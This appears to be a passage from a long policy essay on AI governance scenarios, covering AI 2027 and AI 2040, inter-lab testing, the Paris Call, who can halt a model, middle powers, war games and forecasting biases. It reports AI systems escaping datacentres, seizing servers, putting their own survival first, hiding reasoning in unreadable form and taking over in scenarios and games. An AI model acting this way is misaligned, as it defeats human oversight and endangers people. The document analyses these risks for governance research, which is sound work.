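But destroying computers doesn't erase what researchers have learned, and total transparency would have given that knowledge to everyone. The plan tries to limit this problem by getting most progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Hidden chips would also matter far more after a collapse. If both sides destroyed the large datacentres, a country that had secretly kept 1.5% of its chips could have most of the computing power left.

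Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes the openness but says the plan "really contains only half of a deal", because it has no procedure for making decisions. If American officials thought a training run was safe and Chinese officials disagreed, the monitors would show both sides that the run was happening, but the two governments would still need a way to settle the argument.

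### What developers share now

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in most tests. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions when it was unsure, while o3 answered more of them and made more mistakes.

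The exchange shows that close competitors can test each other's models for danger without revealing much about their capabilities, because customers were already using those models. That also limits the exchange's value, because a company would be much more reluctant to let a competitor test a model it used only internally.

An independent evaluator can avoid some of this difficulty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered METR's questions for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and Planned Obsolescence reports that all four said their models didn't use neuralese. A company that knows its competitors haven't adopted neuralese has less reason to adopt it for speed, as Elaris does. But these were the companies' own statements, and the companies could redact what METR published.

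The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is broader and covers both warnings and methods (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection that could include testing tools. They also commit to sharing information and to early warning systems.

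The wording on warnings is weaker than that commitment. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. An alert about control failures could have been useful in May 2026, but OpenAI's staff might not have sent one because they didn't understand what the agents' message board meant.

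The declaration also does little to help countries check on one another. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's version, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), doesn't. Neither version gives one country a way to inspect another's datacentres. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks enforcement power.

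The first list had six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, while Sakana AI, a Japanese company, was missing from the Dutch government's list. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. An alert system among the signatories would connect OpenAI with Anthropic, but not with Google or any Chinese developer.

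## Who gets to decide, and who is left out?

An alert about a dangerous model does little good unless it reaches someone who can stop the model. In *AI 2027*, only a handful of executives and politicians can make that choice, and almost everyone else learns of their decisions late.

### The cast of *AI 2027*

| What they can do | Who | How they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | The ten voting members of the Oversight Committee | Decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 |
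| Choose | The President | Refuses China's treaty in one ending, and merges the American companies in the other |
| Choose | OpenBrain's chief executive | Runs the company and proposes the compromise on Agent-4 |
| Choose | China's General Secretary | Pools China's AI research in one project and offers a treaty |
| Warn | OpenBrain's safety team, the whistleblower and outside evaluators | Report that a model is dangerous |
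| React | Congress, allied governments, Britain's AI institute and the public | Issue subpoenas, hold summits, complain and protest |
| Hardly act | Courts, chip suppliers, most workers and most countries | Live with the results |

Warnings from outside OpenBrain change little. In July 2027, evaluators get one week with Agent-3-mini, a smaller model that the company is about to release. They find it alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. OpenBrain releases it anyway, though the model resists misuse while it runs on the company's servers. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so the institute knows nothing about the models that OpenBrain uses only internally.

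Some groups have more influence than the table shows. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off because the company's employees protest so strongly. In the slowdown ending, the committee has to decide in 2028 who may use its AI for campaign advice. It gives both major parties the same access, partly because a member might blow the whistle and because Congress, the public and the courts would react badly if the committee picked the next president.

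Elsewhere, Kokotajlo and colleagues have people who could resist a decision go along with it. After the vote to slow down, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to take over the AI projects of OpenBrain's American competitors. According to a footnote, this is possible because the companies' leaders cooperate. They accept token payments, don't sue, and get positions in the merged project. If one of them had sued, a judge might have become one of the most important people in the story.

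Voters don't have much of a choice. In March 2028 most of the public wants AI development to stop, but every candidate promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, appears mainly as a target for Chinese hawks and never sets conditions on its sales.

### Control by a committee of 10 to 20 people

In the slowdown ending, the committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, one of them the President. The full committee must approve any change to the AIs' written rules. Members can also read each other's conversations with the AIs, which makes it harder for one member to plot against the rest. These rules protect members from each other but do much less to protect people outside the committee.

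Kokotajlo and colleagues don't endorse many of the choices in either ending of *AI 2027*, and would probably say that they describe where power would lie, whether or not anyone likes it. By October 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain has kept its best models secret for months, and people can't influence a decision they don't know about.

Some AI takeover scenarios deal at length with the danger of concentrated power. In these scenarios, some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world. An executive could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to one person, and have those AIs build successors with the same loyalty. A president could instead openly claim command of the military's AIs. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but a dictator with loyal AIs would not need them.

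Nobody attempts a coup in the slowdown ending. Some potential plotters fear that their allies would betray them. The AIs also reason in readable English again, which makes a hidden loyalty much easier to detect and so protects people from a coup as well as from the AIs. Even so, a footnote compares the committee to C.S. Lewis's "Conditioners", a few people who can shape all later generations however they please.

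AI 2027 plainly doesn't endorse rule by a small committee. It uses secrecy to explain why so few people decide, but that explains October 2027 better than the two years before. By late 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on datacentres that draw two gigawatts of power. This required the agreement of investors, chip makers, electricity companies and local authorities, any of whom could have refused or set conditions without knowing anything about Agent-4.

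### What 81 papers leave out

The academic literature has a similar gap, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). For *AI going rogue?*, they reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. On 27 September 2024, they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mention AI together with phrases such as "human extinction". They found 188 distinct papers and narrowed these to 81 by reading the abstracts and then the papers more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 and recorded how it defined AI, how it estimated risk, and what social and material conditions it discussed.

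Almost none of the papers discussed those conditions. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing, and paid little attention to who owns and regulates the infrastructure or what politics would allow. Bareis and colleagues list several subjects that no paper used as a starting point, including the international struggle over chips, financial bubbles and the concentration of AI infrastructure in few hands. Among the few exceptions, one paper pointed to physical limits on chipmaking, and another argued that a profit-seeking corporate economy already manipulates people better than any human could.

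This criticism applies only partly to *AI 2027*, which came out six months after the search. The scenario tracks each country's share of computing power and includes smuggled chips, export controls and a partial nationalisation. But presidents and chief executives make nearly all the decisions about these resources, and the people who build the chips or finance the datacentres rarely decide anything.

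Bareis and colleagues also conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence isn't enough to support this, because a paper that ignores chip factories has an incomplete argument but could still describe a real danger. The review also gives few counts of how many of the 81 papers share each fault, and it acknowledges that critics seem to publish outside the two databases. It is more useful for its list of questions to ask about any such story, including whether the story considers ownership and regulation and whether its authors benefit from the attention.

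### Other countries in the later scenarios

Other countries matter more in *AI 2040*, though mostly after America and China have made their deal. Hamamoto reports that most of the world joins the resulting Consortium within a year. Because research is public and progress is slow, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. America gets 35% of the world's AI computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. In *AI 2027*, everyone else has only about 20% of the computing power in August 2027.

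According to a footnote, the 45% goes mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with datacentres or chip factories. A country with none of these would have a weak claim. Individual incomes are also unequal. American adults receive a yearly dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere receive $1,200 and $9,000 on average, so the American payment is about 38 times as large in 2032 and about 110 times as large in 2035. The authors call this "a concession to political reality" and don't consider it fair.

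Under the plan, the AI Futures Project expects countries to ban a training practice when a majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", agrees that it is unsafe. Suppose clout matched each side's share of computing power. America and China together would have 55% and could outvote everyone else. If the two disagreed, the other countries could decide with their 45%, but only if they voted together.

The critic who called the plan half a deal objects that it gives powerful countries a better view of each other and then lets them decide by force. The AI Futures Project replies that its team debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better design if someone proposed one. The team also thinks its loose arrangement is a big improvement on what exists now. That is probably true for France or India, but a poor country with no chips might see little difference.

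Some countries serve mainly as sites for other countries' datacentres. To make the deal hard to break, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could seize or destroy them. Canada and Mongolia would take on serious military risk, and Hamamoto's summary doesn't describe what they get in return. In Plan C, a coalition of Britain, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea pushes for an agreement that would prevent runaway AI progress and let its members build frontier models. The attempt fails because America won't admit Chinese inspectors, so the coalition's decisions don't change the outcome.

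A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement said it left out another option, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The reader argues that the companies are unpopular, that the legal powers exist, and that a president who believed in superintelligence would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. The team's Plan B is similar, since it merges the major American companies into a project under the President. But the team doesn't combine a takeover with the verified slowdown. Government ownership might make it easier to open the companies to inspectors, though it would also put more power in one person's hands.

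Europe has real decisions to make in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, especially in the Plateau scenario, where AI progress stalls. European countries use the stall to catch up, announcing projects worth billions of euros, and one country's leading company nearly matches its American and Chinese competitors. In one of the two endings, an American company then publishes the weights of a powerful model, so anyone can download and modify it. Campaigners ask for regulation, but European governments decline because such models let them improve public services without sending sensitive data abroad.

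In December 2027, a research group removes the model's safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. America, Europe and China ban the open publication of very large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. European governments made an important decision for sensible reasons, and it turned out badly.

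Europe does less in the Big AI scenario, where a few companies dominate and European governments stall over internal disagreements. The Centre for Future Generations warns that concentrated control over AI threatens sovereignty elsewhere, particularly in the EU. Across these two scenarios, Europe has more freedom where AI is weaker, so its best chance to influence a dangerous model may come before anyone has built one.

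### Who could stop a model in late 2026

Real companies like the fictional OpenBrain have boards, shareholders and regulators, but few of these could order a company to stop using a model internally.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the seven co-founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust could help replace directors who ignored a warning, but that takes time, and the new directors would still have to give the order.

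The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The committee's power over a model that OpenAI never plans to release is less explicit.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. None of these evaluators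 can stop a model, but they have much better access than the evaluators in *AI 2027*, who get a week with a product and never see Agent-4.

| Body | Stop training or internal use? | Stop a release? | Demand information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Only through the directors it elects | Only through those directors | Mainly through those directors |
| Anthropic's founders | Yes, where they run the company, but not through the share alone | The same | Yes, as executives |
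| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards, with no explicit power to halt | Yes | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | No, they can only advise and publish | No | Within the access each company grants |
| US federal task force | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| EU AI Office | Doubtful if the company uses the model only internally | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| US states | Only through a court | Only through a court | Yes, where state law requires reports |

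The federal task force is the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A task force can advise the President and coordinate agencies, but it needs a law or a presidential order to command a private company. The President might try the Defense Production Act, as in *AI 2027*. That law is mainly for getting companies to produce things, so a company told to stop a training run would have good reason to sue.

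The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can ask for documents, test models and recommend fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. California can require companies to report incidents and publish safety plans. Florida has asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI, so judges may have a larger role than they do in the story.

Executives and directors have the clearest power to stop a model like Agent-4, which never leaves the company, so the small cast of *AI 2027* is realistic on this point. *AI 2027* gives the government more formal power than it has now, since none of the bodies in the table gives an official a vote inside a company. Amodei's proposal to let the government block risky training would narrow that difference.

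### What middle powers could do together

Middle powers are countries with some wealth and influence but no realistic chance of winning an AI race alone. Many have little computing power to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no large, publicly known clusters of AI chips in operation. The very large sites that Australia and France plan would at best match what the leaders built years earlier. Carnegie argues that the countries hosting the datacentres will shape who controls AI and how people use it.

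A country without such sites can ally itself with America or China. Chatham House describes this as a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to share its AI for many years. It recommends that such countries put the terms in writing, monitor the risks and keep a way out. On LessWrong, eva b calls the same choice the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower must avoid an AI catastrophe and then respect its allies' sovereignty when nobody can force it to. Lifland estimates that a race has a 25% chance of avoiding takeover. If the winner then had a 50% chance of respecting its allies' sovereignty, the wager would succeed about one time in eight.

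Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* proposes that the allies that supply America with chips and chipmaking equipment keep doing so in return for guaranteed access to its best AI. America needs its allies' help to beat China, particularly from these suppliers. Later, the suppliers could demand kill switches that would let them destroy the computers in American datacentres if America cut off their access.

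The weakness of this plan is that withholding chips works slowly. If America's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year, stopping all deliveries would leave America with about 11% fewer chips than planned after two months and 50% fewer after a year. An embargo in October 2027 would barely have affected the vote on Agent-4. The allies would have to ask for the kill switches while America still needed its allies, perhaps before their own voters saw any reason for such an extraordinary demand. Forethought expects that demand to come late, once the world has understood how much advanced AI matters strategically, and by then America might need its allies less.

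Middle powers could also build advanced AI together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests a partnership of "bridge powers" and cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker, as precedents. A successful project would reduce its members' dependence on America and China, and give them experts who could judge a superpower's safety claims. It could also add a competitor to the AI race, and more competitors tend to make a race more dangerous. If the project starts years behind, it would add less to that danger but also give its members less bargaining power.

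eva b's own proposal is for middle powers to prevent superintelligence instead of trying to share in it. They would sign a binding agreement without waiting for America or China to join, put economic pressure on countries that carried on, and eventually back this with military deterrence. A group of countries that renounced superintelligence themselves could make that demand with more credibility than one that was building it.

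America would probably respond by offering individual members better terms if they left, or by threatening their trade. The coalition's size would matter less than whether it included the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the chipmakers Taiwan and South Korea. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on America for protection against their neighbours, so they could also be among the hardest members to keep.

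## How far can stories and war games be trusted about these decisions?

Any prediction of how America would treat such a coalition is a guess about what people do under pressure. Researchers can partly test such guesses with war games or tabletop exercises, in which players act as presidents, executives and sometimes the AI, and a facilitator decides what follows from their choices.

### What players have chosen

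Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the AI Futures Project has run about 100 of these games. Most start a few months before AI can do AI research by itself, and six or seven turns cover about a year. Players are supposed to do what they think their character would realistically do.

The games usually play out much like *AI 2027*. America and China race, the President struggles with the companies for power, and an angry public "usually doesn't accomplish much". By the end, people have put AIs in charge of so much that misaligned ones could easily take over. In quite a few games, though not most, America and China agree to shut AI down, often after a shock such as an AI escaping from a datacentre, but by then it is usually too late. About four games reached nearly the same position, with most datacentres off, one or both governments running a small secret project on smuggled chips, and a rogue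 AI moving between laptops to avoid the police. The players ran out of time before anyone won.

In one game, the AIs at several companies said they might be unable to align the next generation and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster. OpenBrain's executives make the same choice, but they can say their evidence is inconclusive, whereas the AIs had warned these players directly.

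Someone who played in two of the games reported online that the result depended on which government was worried. Humans won easily when a cautious and competent American government led a pause. When China was the cautious one, it had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unafraid, and the AIs won easily. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

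An older game, Intelligence Rising, has fuller records. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its AI research effort and picks two policies, and can keep either choice secret.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Some teams paused before AI reached that level, and this often prevented a catastrophe, but the facilitators add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. In a few games, the parties agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one with a large research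 programme cheated.

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested what officials might do after losing control of an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts. The players advised the President after a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks.

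In all four sessions, players then wanted to work with China. In the first turn, when China was a suspect, they had also discussed confronting it, for example by moving forces to deter an attack on Taiwan. They thought America could not do both, so the most important question was who had launched the attack. Some players in every session wanted AI research to continue during the crisis, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

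Two exercises from 2026 involved serving officials, though they concerned misuse and cyberdefence rather than takeover. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior German, Dutch and French officials in the role of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a model from a developer the government had funded. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure, and the officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. They had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one.

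In May, US Army officials and technology executives played through a cyber crisis set in 2027. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army was afterwards considering whether to give AI agents more autonomy in wartime. OpenBrain makes a similar choice when it lets Agent-4 guard its network. People under attack may loosen their control over AI because they need its speed.

| Game | Players per session | Sessions | Slowing down or cooperating | How the outcome is settled |
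|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | About a dozen in one session, chosen for their experience | About 100 | Shutdown deals in a minority of games, mostly too late | Facilitator's rulings, with the AI's values set by dice or by its player |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8–12, most groups including some AI specialists | 43 | Some early pauses, few agreements, no delay at the end | Facilitator's rulings and dice |
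| RAND's loss-of-control exercise | 11–14 officials and analysts | 4 | All four groups wanted to work with China against a rogue AI | No score, only notes on the discussion |
| European cabinet exercise | 15–20 senior officials | 3 | Officials wanted international cooperation but found negotiations too slow | No score, only findings from the discussion |

### Referees, dice and the last turn

Steven Adler played the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's games. A member of the *AI 2027* team ran the game, and AI improved at the pace the scenario forecasts. Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he began by rolling dice for his character's values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival before humanity's good. In some other games, the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned.

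The share of games that end in takeover depends heavily on the designers' assumptions. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dice roll makes the AI misaligned in 60% of games, and a misaligned AI wins 90% of the time. Takeover then happens in 54% of games. If the designers had set the chance of misalignment at 20%, the same choices by the players would have led to takeover in 18% of games.

Intelligence Rising has the same weakness. Its designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates" the growing alarm about runaway competition, but the games can't independently confirm that alarm because the race is partly built into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The three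 facilitators designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

The rules of a war game matter most on the last turn. Several teams often finish the most advanced AI on that turn, when a team that delays may lose its chance to meet its conditions for winning. Executives at a real company expect it to exist next year, and they could lose their jobs, their customers or their lives. OpenAI paused work on its models four times in 2026, which nobody would have predicted from 43 games in which no team held back at the end. But those pauses were short, and OpenAI was not about to deploy an AI that it expected to win the race.

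The choice of players probably made play more cautious, if anything. At least 39 of the 43 groups included people working in or training for AI development or governance, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where many people worry about AI risk. If even these players would not delay, the pressure to deploy in the game must be strong, though it may come as much from wanting to win as from anything in the real world.

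Players also bring their own ideas about other countries. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government usually takes safety at least as seriously as the American one. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in America and none in China, and most players were American or European. The games are therefore better evidence of what Western AI specialists expect from China than of what China would do. Kokotajlo thinks China's real leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously at present.

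A game also can't reveal a move that no player thinks of. Adler points out that a superintelligence would probably have made better plans than any of his. The reader who objected to *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending thought of several plausible ways for Agent-4 to resist that had never come up in the team's games. A move's absence from the games is therefore weak evidence that a real AI wouldn't try it.

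There were also too few games to give a precise success rate. Of the roughly ten that started with America and China interested in a deal, about two ended in AI takeover. That is a success rate of about 80%, close to Lifland's estimate of 72% for Plan A. But even if the games were independent and perfectly realistic, two takeovers in ten would be consistent with any true success rate between about 44% and 97%. The same team also supplied both the estimate and the games' referees, so the agreement between the estimate and the results is weak support for either. Avoiding takeover did not always mean a good outcome, either. Kokotajlo recalls a game in which the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

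More games would reduce the effect of chance. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, and the AI Futures Project has looked for a developer to build an online version that millions of people could play, according to *help the ai 2027 team make an online agi wargame*. Language models could play the other characters. But if every game makes the same assumption about alignment, playing more of them would only measure the consequences of that assumption more precisely.

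The reasons players give for their decisions may be more useful than how often they win. War on the Rocks, an outlet on military affairs, argues this about games played only once or twice, and recommends a careful discussion afterwards. In the Kokotajlo game, for example, the executives ignored their AIs' warning because they expected their rivals to carry on. Researchers can check whether executives at real companies expect the same, and the reason also suggests what might change their minds, such as proof that their rivals had stopped too.

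### How details change a judgement

The way a writer tells a scenario can affect readers' probability estimates, even though readers make no choices in it. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Half estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations.

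In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported average estimates of 0.14% for a suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations and 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland together with that suspension. (The averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake of rating a combination as more likely than one of its parts the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a cause for the suspension, and people find an event more believable when they can see how it would happen.

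A reader who doubts that AI will take over by 2030 may likewise find it easier to believe after reading in *AI 2027* about a Chinese rival two months behind, a leaked memo and a 6–4 vote, although each added detail makes the whole story less likely. But the experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The analysts who were asked only about the suspension may have guessed too low because they hadn't thought of a cause. A detailed scenario could also correct a reader who had dismissed takeover because they couldn't see how it might happen.

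Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce this mistake. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% of students made the mistake. A reader of *AI 2027* could ask how many of 100 companies in OpenBrain's position would have a rival two months behind, how many of those would find the warning signs, and how many of those would vote to continue.

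Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People usually assign a higher total probability to an event when its description is split into parts, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one study, 120 Stanford students estimated how likely various causes of death were for a random American. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole put the probability at 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

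Suppose a reader gives "AI takeover" a support of 1 and "no takeover" a support of 4, so takeover seems 20% likely. A writer then describes three routes to takeover, each with a support of 0.6. Their total is 1.8, so takeover now seems 31% likely, although the reader has learned nothing new about the world. If the writer also splits the safe outcome into four routes with a support of 1.5 each, that falls to 23%. Scenario sets will therefore tend to make whichever outcome they describe in more detail seem more likely.

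The same effect can exaggerate the importance of one vote. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked experienced car mechanics to estimate how likely different causes were when a car fails to start. The mechanics gave a 22% chance to causes other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. When the list named some of those other causes, such as the ignition, the total chance the mechanics gave them rose to 44%. The mechanics knew that ignitions can fail, but they gave this too little weight when the list didn't mention it.

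*AI 2027* gives the October vote two full endings but covers the earlier choices in a few sentences. A reader who wonders where people lost control will probably think of the vote first and underrate the earlier choices. Writing a short alternative storyline for each of them, such as the switch to unreadable reasoning in March, would make the comparison fairer. It wouldn't show that any of them was decisive, because the added detail would also make them seem more important.

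### Imagining other endings to a real crisis

Hindsight has the opposite effect, because people who know how a crisis ended find it hard to take other endings seriously. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow tested this with experts on international politics in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They asked the experts to judge, at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, how likely it still was to end peacefully and how likely it was to end in more violence.

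Some experts judged the violent endings as a single group, while others judged them in smaller categories, such as fighting that stayed local or spread, and fighting with or without nuclear weapons. Splitting the endings up made violence seem more likely, and made it seem possible until later in the crisis. The effect was larger for experts who were less attached to one general theory. Some of their probabilities for peace and the various kinds of violence added up to more than 100%.

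Imagining alternatives can therefore counteract hindsight, but it can also overcorrect. OpenAI paused after an agent escaped in September 2026, and it could plainly have chosen otherwise, since in July it had resumed testing two days after finding that agents controlled one of its servers. In hindsight, the pause looks like the company's only option. Someone who wrote five vivid stories in which OpenAI didn't pause might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the pause was a lucky accident.

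Unlike the experts in Tetlock and Lebow's study, readers of *AI 2027* don't know the real ending, but their probabilities for all the endings must still add up to 100%. Someone using a scenario can write down a probability for every ending, including "none of these", and check the total before deciding how much a single vote matters. This will reveal when extra detail has inflated several estimates at once, though it won't make them accurate.

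### Stories as tests of plans

The AI Futures Project's main argument for writing scenarios is that a plan can sound sensible until someone has to write down what happens next. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing policy proposals by writing scenarios about them. Kokotajlo made a similar case to 80,000 Hours, citing the saying that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He expects people to muddle through in any case, but thinks they will do better if they have already worked through many possibilities.

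The team's own work gives some support for this. The team noticed the missing inspection technology while writing *AI 2040*. The games also helped. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors had thought that ordinary audits would probably be enough and that opening all AI research to the public was merely nice to have, but in the Plan A games that ended in takeover, governments had kept the research closed. This shows one way a slowdown without full openness could fail, though it doesn't prove that full openness is necessary.

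A scenario can expose a gap in a plan even if the rest of its plot is improbable. A treaty that needs inspectors to detect hidden chips has a problem if nobody can detect them, whether the story takes place in 2027 or 2035. A story in which the plan works is much weaker evidence, because its writers can add a helpful event whenever they need one. *AI 2040* can show what a wise president would need, but not how likely the country is to have one. Critics of a plan are better placed to test it because they have no reason to overlook its flaws.

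RAND's exercise was also most useful for finding gaps in America's preparations. Its players couldn't agree on whether civilians should help by destroying infected machines, and nobody can say how a real cabinet would decide. But the players kept asking for things America lacked, including a quick way to identify who was behind an AI attack, communications a rogue AI could not compromise, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing such an emergency. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes a participant in a similar exercise in Washington in April 2025 who said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. Officials can check that claim without believing any particular story about AI takeover, and they could set up the channel to Beijing before they need it.

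## What do past decisions under catastrophic uncertainty show?

In eight cases between 1939 and 2019, physicists, presidents, naval officers, engineers and regulators had reason to fear a disaster, didn't know how likely it was, and could either stop or carry on. Unlike players in a war game, they had real lives at stake, and many of them left letters, orders and memos that historians can check. The cases differ in who could decide, what evidence they had, what they would have lost by stopping, and whether there was one decision at all.

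### Keeping fission secret, 1939–40

In January 1939, physicists in New York heard that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and this chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he had proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

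Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi refused. Both men wanted to be careful, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. By mid-March, the Columbia group had measured about two neutrons released per split, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to follow the majority, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold off publishing their papers.

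Szilard designed his plan to protect physicists' careers. They would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the group in Paris, refused. He believed in open science, and he expected others to publish if he didn't, which could cost his team the money it needed for nuclear power research. As far as he knew, only two refugees were behind the plan. An American news release had also wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced his team's discovery.

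*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to keep results secret to the publication of one letter. That explanation looks incomplete, because in Weart's account Szilard told Joliot that the Washington result was different and harmless, and Joliot still decided to publish.

On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The news led physicists in Britain and Germany to warn their governments, and official research programmes followed. The secrecy plan had needed nearly everyone's cooperation. If ten laboratories each have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, independently of the others, the chance that all ten keep it is 35%.

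In 1940 the physicists succeeded, at least in America, in keeping sensitive fission research out of print. Almost all important American physics papers went through a few journals, so Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to the editors instead of persuading every laboratory. His committee read fission papers before publication and held back the sensitive ones, promising to publish them later with their original dates. The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the procedure six months earlier.

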